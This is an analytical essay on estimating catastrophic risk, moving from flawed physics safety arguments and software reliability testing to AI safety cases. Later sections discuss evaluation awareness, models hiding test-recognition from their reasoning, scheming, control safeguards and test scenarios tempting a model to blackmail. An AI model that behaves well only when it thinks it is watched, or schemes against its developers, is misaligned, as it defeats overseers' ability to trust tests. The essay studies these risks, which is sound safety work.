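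The same calculation applies to the influenza dispute. A reader might give Fouchier's argument a 99.9% chance of being sound and, in case it is unsound, use Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, one in 10,000 per laboratory-year. That reader should put the chance of a pandemic at about one in ten million per year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low. If a report gives a 10% chance of disaster, doubts about its argument could raise or lower the figure, and a small doubt would hardly change it. If a report gives one in a billion, almost any plausible value of P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong, is higher, so doubt raises the total. The risk that the argument is wrong remains even when a report puts the probability of catastrophe at zero.

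### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues sort argument failures by where the mistake lies. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, which includes the positions and masses of the asteroid and the Earth and perhaps those of other planets. Finally, the astronomer calculates the asteroid's path. The argument is sound if the theory (T) and the model (M) are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculation (C) is correct:

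P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Calculations can fail for trivial reasons. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. Theories fail less often, but the consequences can be larger. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing heat inside it.

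In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, the designers' model was wrong. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the planned yield as 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the fuel, lithium deuteride, in which 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses readily, but neglected the contribution of the remaining lithium-7. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing much more tritium. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

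The designers understood the nuclear physics and knew the stakes were high. They also allowed for some error, with a predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons according to Ord and colleagues. But a range calculated from a model cannot account for a reaction that the model leaves out.

Checking the arithmetic would not have helped either. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, whom a physicist asked to check the calculation of whether a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he could not vouch for the formulas for how nitrogen and oxygen nuclei would react, because no experiment had reached the necessary energies. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check only the arithmetic.

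### How often arguments fail

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other work. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. One statistical study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Honest mistakes, rather than misconduct, accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum for the error rate.

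Ord and colleagues suggest that risk assessors make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They start from hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them, and choose a lower rate because risk assessors probably calculate more reliably and have more time to check.

Retracted biomedical papers are a poor guide to how often physics reviews checked by outsiders are wrong, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. But to take the one in a billion figure above at face value, a reviewer would need the chance that the argument is wrong to be well below one in 100,000, and it is hard to name a field with an error rate that low.

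### What this means for the collider reports

The CERN theorists' strangelet argument, which produced the one in 50 million bound, has about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the bound, which works out at two in a billion per year. Reviewers had missed a flaw in the collider arguments, the survivors' bias, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out when Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years.

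For the LHC, Ord and colleagues did not estimate the probability of disaster. They asked what the unknown probabilities would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. Under Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, that chance would have to be below one in 100 billion. Ord and colleagues thought that even the 0.15% bound was too bold to assume without a substantial argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question and that a group with expertise beyond physics should continue the work.

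Mangano had mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a lecture. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, replied that the upper bound on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong, and used error rates from other research to put that chance at roughly one in 10 or one in 100. The one in 10 comes from a survey of statistical results in two leading journals, where most of the errors were in rounding or transcription, and few of those would overturn a conclusion. Johnson's upper bound also allows for the possibility that disaster is certain if the assessment is wrong, though Johnson accepts that a flawed assessment would not make the collider dangerous.

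### Treating all doubt as certain failure

Software engineers have worked out what this pessimistic assumption costs. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked what this implies about the next use. The expert has not specified how bad the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases. On the most pessimistic assumption, the system always fails in those cases, and in the other 99% it fails exactly once in 10,000 uses. The expected probability of failure is then

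0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

or about one in 100. More generally, if the expert's doubt is *x* and the claimed limit is *y*, the expected probability of failure can be as high as *x* + *y* − *xy*. This is the argument-failure formula with P(X | not A) set to one.

The expert's doubt affects the result much more than the claimed limit does. If the expert claimed a limit of one in a billion with the same 99% confidence, the result would still be about one in 100. To guarantee a result of one in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in the limit of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative to be useful on its own.

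Trials improve the figure quickly, because a system that always fails would fail its first trial. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident in a limit of one in 2,000. The expert can guarantee only about one in 95 before any trials, but about one in 1,750 after 50 trials without a failure. More successful trials can never improve the guarantee beyond one in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

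The trials must represent real use, and the testers must recognise every failure. These conditions are realistic for a component such as a shutdown system but much harder to meet for a catastrophe, because thousands of ordinary uses may never include the circumstances that would cause one.

British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B. The plant's design required its software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted that figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence. But according to Bishop and colleagues, it was never clear how confident the assessors had been in either figure. Members of a later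 study group suggested pairing ALARP with "as confident as reasonably practicable", but regulators had not formally adopted this when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

### What a second argument adds

A second safety argument can protect against faulty reasoning much as Sizewell's hardware system protected against faulty software. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

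Now suppose that both arguments depend on a premise with a one in 10,000 chance of being false. The chance that both fail is then at least one in 10,000, so the second argument reduces the chance of failure about tenfold instead of a thousandfold. Further arguments that use the same premise would add almost nothing. In the one in a billion example, the total probability of catastrophe would fall from about one in ten million to about one in 90 million. That figure assumes that the risk if both arguments fail is still one in 10,000. It may be higher, because if two good arguments fail, the experts probably misunderstand something important.

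Assessors are rarely sure that their arguments are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence in a claim about some software and automated analysis of the code provides 90%. If the arguments are independent, the doubts multiply:

5% × 10% = 0.5%

If the assessor is only 90% confident that the two arguments are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone, which seems too low. When one argument covers nothing the other doesn't, their own rule is to keep the confidence of the stronger one, here 95%. Applying that rule to the 10% chance that the arguments are not independent gives about 99%. The second argument then cuts the doubt from 5% to about 1%, compared with 0.5% if the arguments were certain to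 be independent.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a case in which the shared premise is that the software's specification is correct. One argument is a proof that the software meets its specification, and the other is a series of tests without failures. If the specification is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong thing, and testers who rely on the same specification may accept wrong outputs as correct. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt left by the first to a third.

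Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful second argument can sometimes lower confidence. This could happen, for instance, if faulty specifications were easier to satisfy than correct ones. A successful proof would then be some evidence that the specification is faulty, which would also cast doubt on the tests. They left open whether this happens with real experts and real systems.

By this standard the 2008 black-hole paper is well built, and Ord and colleagues praise it for combining arguments that do not all depend on evaporation. But the same two physicists wrote every part, and people can have the same blind spots even when their arguments rest on different premises. In 2007, for example, a magnet unit built for the LHC exploded during a test. According to the head of the laboratory that made it, quoted by Johnson, four engineering reviews had missed a "very simple balance of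 forces".

To catch such errors, Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a red team try to show that the disaster could happen. They also suggest checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. They think these measures could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, but they offer no data to support this.

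### Flawed arguments with true conclusions

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and in mathematics this seems to be the usual case. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* recounts that German publishers preparing David Hilbert's collected papers found them full of errors. The mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them, and all but one of the papers could be fixed without major changes to the theorems. If safety arguments are similar, P(X | not A) is tiny and the correction hardly matters. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found supports this view, since fixing it weakened the bound on vacuum decay by a factor of only about 14.

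But mathematicians usually try to prove claims they already have good reason to believe. If the argument for a safety claim fails, the claim's credibility depends on what other support it has, and that varies with the kind of failure. An arithmetic error in the white-dwarf calculation would not weaken the reasons for doubting that extra dimensions exist or for expecting black holes to evaporate. If the mistake were in the basic physics, less of this other support would remain. Ord and colleagues' refusal to assume a figure below 0.15% therefore seems too cautious for an arithmetic error, but reasonable for a failure of theory.

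It makes sense to estimate the risk separately for each kind of failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slip has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring and, if it occurred, would leave a one in a million risk of catastrophe. A failure of theory has a one in 10,000 chance and would leave a one in 1,000 risk. The slip adds 10⁻⁹ to the total risk and the failure of theory adds 10⁻⁷, so the rarer mistake adds a hundred times as much. An AI developer has little else to rely on if a model is capable of causing the harm and the argument for its safeguards fails.

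### How large the correction should be

Another objection is that nobody has a principled way of choosing the numbers. If the chance of argument failure could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 10, and the risk given failure anywhere from one in a million to one in 100, the correction could be anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³, a ten-million-fold range. Sandberg conceded in a 2008 blog post, *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*, that it was not clear what the right kind of estimate would be.

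Ord and colleagues reply that even serious doubts about their method leave most of the correction in place. In their example, they raise a reported probability of one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should still arrive at about one in ten million. This argument is a good reason to make some correction, but it does not settle how large it should be.

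Past experience can help estimate how much risk an assessment misses. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used a model of the Space Shuttle that included the lessons of its two fatal accidents. They estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the real risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown, and that by the 87th flight it was about three times. They argue that NASA, which routinely requires reserves for cost and weight, should require similar margins for risk.

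These multiples come from a vehicle with a risk of several per cent per flight, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for a calculated risk of one in a billion. Five times one in a billion is only one in 200 million. The risk added by a possible flaw in the argument does not shrink with the reported figure, so multiplying that figure by a fixed margin can leave the total far too low.

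Working backwards, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC, is probably the better approach. Suppose the risk threshold is one in a million and reviewers think that a failed argument would leave a one in 100 risk. The chance that the argument fails then has to be below one in 10,000. Reviewers can often say whether they would trust an argument that far, even though they may be unable to say exactly how reliable it is.

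### Whether "we might be wrong" is evidence

Some critics object to giving such doubts any weight. In *Unknown unknowns*, a column for *Physics World*, Crease (2016) compares warnings about the LHC to Donald Rumsfeld's case for invading Iraq. Crease calls the appeal to unknown unknowns a fallacy because it treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act. The column distinguishes established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and records of actual events, from "fictive" ones, which rest on untested assumptions. In Crease's example, somebody could invent a theory that poetry drives people to mass murder, but banning poets because of it would be unjust.

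Crease is right that "you never know" is not evidence for any particular disaster. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology, calls such claims mere possibility arguments, and they can be made for benefits as easily as for harms. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to do so.

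The argument-failure formula needs more than the mere possibility that a safety argument is wrong. Its estimate of how often experts make mistakes comes from counts of actual retractions and dosing errors. The calculated probability of a collider disaster, however, depends on theories that nobody has tested under all the relevant conditions. That makes it fictive by Crease's definition, so it cannot justify confidence in the collider's safety if fictive probabilities cannot justify caution.

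The LHC's critics had also described a specific way the collider could cause a catastrophe, based on published theories. Some physicists joked that quantum mechanics gave the collider a tiny chance of producing dragons, which Johnson calls a straw man. *My adventures in demonology* similarly distinguishes worries about black holes and strangelets, which came from serious physics and needed a substantial answer, from a worry that alien gods might object to the accelerator, which would not need one.

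*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses catastrophic risk from AI, points out that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny, so the worry that attending to tiny probabilities would forbid almost everything hardly applies.

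## What tests and expert judgement can show about an AI model

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how likely it is to cause a kind of catastrophe that no model has caused yet. Most of the evidence comes from tests of the model and expert opinion. Tests can put an upper limit on how often the model fails under test conditions, but that limit is rarely low enough when a failure would be a catastrophe, and the results can be worthless if the model detects that it is being tested. Experts can weigh factors that nobody can test, but they disagree widely.

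### What a clean record proves

A clean record of *n* independent runs puts the failure rate *p* below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit comes from setting the chance of such a record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and taking logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. 10,000 clean runs therefore support a limit of 3 in 10,000, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases that only to 4.6 million. At 95% confidence, a single failure raises the three million to about 4.7 million, provided the developer leaves the safeguard unchanged.

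Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can give an unseen side effect a higher figure than its true frequency, because a small trial cannot support a low limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

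OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but the upper limit it supports on the failure rate depends on the number of cases. A hundred cases without a failure would support a limit of 3%, and 10,000 would support 0.03%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

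### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Software engineers worked out the limits of testing in the 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect from a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

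*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. A program with 1,000 clean hours behind it therefore has even odds of failing within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, a model with a million clean test conversations has even odds of failing within the next million, and a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would get through those in about 15 minutes.

An observer can justify more confidence in a system than a test alone supports only by having some confidence in it beforehand. Suppose the system must have even odds of surviving a million hours, and the tester can test it for only 1,000 hours. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the tester must already believe before the test that it comes very close to doing so.

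A developer might point instead to its record with earlier models, an argument Littlewood and Strigini also considered. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty safe releases, the chance that the next is unsafe is therefore one in 22. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the previous ones, but developers release new models largely because the new models can do more.

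Finding and fixing faults improves a system less and less as testing goes on, because common faults show up first and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the total time spent on testing was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures afterwards shows that it has not. Retraining an AI model after a failed test produces a new model, so strictly speaking the count of runs without failure restarts at zero.

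In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that software meets aviation's reliability requirements. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight means one failure in about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, testers could expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure. They concluded that testing could not establish such reliability, and that assuming separately written backup programs would fail independently would not solve the problem.

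Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their conclusion: testers could measure very low failure rates in a system that receives few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Language models have an advantage over flight computers here because they are easy to copy. A million copies could complete ten billion hours of testing in about 14 months, and a large developer could easily run three million short test conversations. The harder problem is that the rule of three assumes test runs are independent and represent real use, which is often untrue for AI models.

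### Where AI models break the rule

Test cases can differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert its reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Suppose that one real conversation in 10,000 is a kind the tests never include, such as a request in a rare language or a task that runs for weeks. The model could fail in all of those conversations and still pass three million tests. Its failure rate in use would then be one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit the tests appeared to support.

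Attackers make this much worse because they look for inputs on which a safeguard fails. If a safeguard fails on one prompt in a million, an ordinary user will probably never see a failure. But an attacker can learn from each refusal, find the weak prompt far sooner than chance would suggest, then reuse and share it. A failure limit per prompt is therefore a poor measure of the risk from attackers, and counting attackers makes more sense. If 20 capable and independent teams each spend a month on a safeguard and all fail, the same calculation gives 95% confidence that a similar team would succeed less than about 14% of the time. That is a far weaker claim than "no failures in three million prompts", but it is more relevant to a safety case about misuse.

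Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results misleading because the model, unlike a flight computer, may behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would misbehave only when it believes that nobody is testing it, and it recognises 90% of tests. Of 10,000 runs without misbehaviour, only the 1,000 that it mistook for real use are evidence about how it behaves in real use, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises 99% of tests, the limit is 3 in 100, and if it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. This calculation requires the share of tests that the model recognised, which nobody can yet measure well.

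### Measuring evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave 12 models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody would act on the output or only score it. The researchers chose the set of questions that worked best for each model from a list of 20, because questions that suited one model could leave another close to guessing.

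The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model scored highest within each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's). Developers have since released stronger models than these.

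A score of 0.89 cannot go straight into the calculation above, because it does not mean that the model spots 89% of tests. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not check. The records of real use came from public sources and contained a lot of coding, and how test-like a record seemed depended partly on which model had produced it.

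Developers more often count how many times a model mentions being tested while it reasons, which gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. This count can move in the opposite direction from the rate at which models identify tests when asked afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Between the two models, the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who reported only unprompted mentions would have shown awareness falling when the ability to recognise tests had more than tripled.

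Researchers would like to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of the records from Claude Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests, this method showed the model privately considering that it might be in a test. It is hard to know how far to trust such figures, because nobody has the right answers to check them against.

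Donnelly and colleagues tried to create cases in which they knew whether a model had recognised a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised a test, and to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in nearly all its answers to two sets of exam-style questions and in about 15% of ordinary conversations. The researchers then tested three families of interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal activity, and found that none could reliably predict the sign before it appeared. The task should have been easy, since the model relied on obvious cues such as the form of an exam question. But the model put the sign in only 5% of its replies to HarmBench, a common safety test, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the tests that matter most in a safety case.

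Recognising a test need not change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Such recognition may also be rare outside safety testing. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition.

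This evidence is reassuring about average behaviour. It is weaker at ruling out a model that behaves differently on the few occasions when it would gain from misbehaving, which an argument about catastrophe has to do. Donnelly and colleagues describe other experiments that did find effects. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly.

Some evaluators have already decided that they cannot use certain results. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another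 model for a similar reason. Withholding a conclusion is the right response, but it leaves the safety case without evidence it needs.

### The inability argument and its expiry

For several years developers could avoid most of these problems by arguing that their models were not capable of causing a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the template's structure. The top claim is that releasing the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and it is divided into a claim about familiar kinds of attack and a claim about new ones.

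For familiar attacks, the developer has to show that the model would not help attackers in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the steps of a real attack and show that the model fails them. The tasks must be no harder than those steps, or failing them would prove nothing. The scores also have to reflect what a determined attacker could get out of the model with extra training data and better tools. Evaluators can't write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so for new kinds of attack the template relies on monitoring. The developer commits to detecting any new attack within a day, revising the safety case within five more days, and taking the model offline a day after that if the claim no longer holds.

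The argument that a model lacked dangerous skills was the strongest one available for early models. It required no trust in the model's intentions, its users or its safeguards, and it would hold even if somebody stole the model. An attacker can get past a model's refusals with prompts, but it is much harder to prompt a model into using a skill it doesn't have. Evaluation awareness also mattered less, because a model could spoil the result only by failing on purpose, and a model too weak for the tasks was unlikely to deceive its testers convincingly.

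The argument works only while models fail the tests, and by September 2026 the leading models were passing many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skill; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings; and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. That month, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

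Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, the developer can no longer cite that test as evidence that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The score does not prove that the model could cause one, because real attacks involve obstacles that tests leave out. A test that every new model passes also cannot show how much more capable the latest one is. Evaluators can write harder tests, but these restore the inability argument only if the model fails them. Inability arguments remain useful for smaller models and for harms that require skills AI still lacks. For cyberattacks by the leading models, the developer now has to argue that safeguards would stop the harm or that the model would not attempt it. The second argument depends on how the model behaves in tests, so evaluation awareness matters most for models whose developers can no longer argue inability.

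### What experts forecast

Testing a model cannot show some things a catastrophe would depend on, such as how many groups would attempt an attack or whether governments would contain it, so assessors have to ask experts. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biological risk that surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

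Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030. Tests that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. If it had, the higher figure in the specialists' conditional forecasts already applied. With compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models, their median forecast fell to 0.4%.

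The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points a year, or one in 83. In the survey by Koessler and colleagues, the highest level that other industries accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths is one in a million. Even with both remedies, the remaining increase of 0.1 points is a thousand times that limit. The forecast covers all the AI models in the world, so a single developer is responsible for only part of the increase, but no plausible share would be near the usual limits.

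A median can hide a lot of disagreement. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which specialists and practised forecasters debated long-term risks for months. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then. The practised forecasters' medians were about 2% and 0.4%, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. For one wording of the question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 14%.

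The choice between median and mean matters when a safety case includes such figures. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%. The median is 0.1%, but a decision-maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is about 2.1%. Reporting only the median would discard the one opinion that could change the decision. If there are good reasons to discount the tenth expert, the safety case should state them.

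Forecasters' track records help little in choosing between their estimates and those of specialists. Forecasters build strong records on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record on events that happen at most once. Specialists know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to be dangerous may also be more likely to study its dangers. These surveys do show that experts are far from agreeing on a catastrophe probability of one in a million, so a developer who claims that figure must supply evidence that the experts lacked.

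### From a 3% chance of scheming to 0.25%

Scheming means that a model hides aims its developers would reject, typically by behaving well until it can act on them. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considered whether a company could rule out scheming in an AI system better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Greenblatt suggested 0.25% as a rough limit on the existential risk a company may impose over its lifetime. This limit is fairly lenient, since 0.25% of the world's population is about 20 million people.

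Greenblatt then considered a case in which the model's design, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and the system's own behaviour all pointed away from scheming. Greenblatt thought this about 15% likely, and even then would put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would take further evidence that is about 13 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

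Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds. A 3% probability is odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Dividing by 13 gives odds of 0.0024, or a probability of 0.24%, just under the limit. The table shows how the result changes with the starting probability and the strength of the further evidence.

| Chance of scheming after favourable evidence | After a further 4 to 1 | After a further 10 to 1 | After a further 13 to 1 |
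|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.85% |
| 3% (Greenblatt) | 0.77% | 0.31% | 0.24% |
| 0.75% (four times as optimistic) | 0.19% | 0.08% | 0.06% |

A ratio of 13 to 1 is harder to establish than it sounds. If a safe model always passes some new test, the test can supply the whole ratio only if it lets through no more than one schemer in 13. Researchers could measure this by training models to scheme and running the test on them. They would have to catch 38 out of 38 to be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than one in 13. But a model trained to scheme may be easier to catch than one that started scheming without such training. If a real schemer recognised the test more than one time in 13 and behaved well whenever it did, the ratio would be below 13, however often the researchers repeated the test.

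The further evidence could instead show that safeguards would contain a scheming model, which Greenblatt calls control. Greenblatt thought there was a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction could not be achieved this way without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction could not. Neither reduction would be enough if the starting figure were 3%.

The 3% is a personal judgement, and Greenblatt accepts that such estimates depend heavily on a person's starting estimate. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a reason for a lower one. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 can reason at length and know a lot about how developers train AI, but their written reasoning shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training, even in a version whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. This is real evidence, but it depends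 on models writing down what drives their behaviour, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest that models increasingly leave some of it out.

Greenblatt's calculation also treats scheming as certain to cause the catastrophe. If a scheming system had only a one in ten chance of succeeding, a 3% chance of scheming would mean a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, and hardly any further evidence would be needed. But for a system more capable than any human expert, the one in ten estimate would itself need to be justified.

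### How confident to be in the whole argument

A safety case combines many such judgements, so readers need to know how far to trust the result. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a claim from the confidence in it. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the claim is that the day will be sunny and the confidence is 95%. A developer can therefore make a strong claim with low confidence, such as "no cyber risk", or a weaker claim with higher confidence, such as that the yearly chance of a specified loss is below some limit.

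They tested this on a small part of the institute's cyber template, the promise to detect a new attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components, counting both the evidence and the assumptions that link it to the claims. If all seven must hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in the promise requires a confidence *c* in each, where

*c*⁷ = 0.95

so *c* is about 99.3%. Adding up the doubts instead, which gives a cautious answer even if the components are related, leads to almost the same figure. With the less flattering inputs that they used as an illustration, such as 60% confidence that monitoring would catch every new attack within a day, multiplying gave 20% for the whole promise and adding up the doubts gave zero.

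A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had 70, each would need about 99.93% confidence for the total to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach even 99.3% for claims about future events. They also point out that the method penalises thoroughness, because writing down another assumption always lowers the total, even though the case already depended on it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who designed the method, recommend such numbers mainly for less critical systems. For a catastrophe, 95% confidence is usually too low, because the remaining 5% doubt is larger than the risk the case claims.

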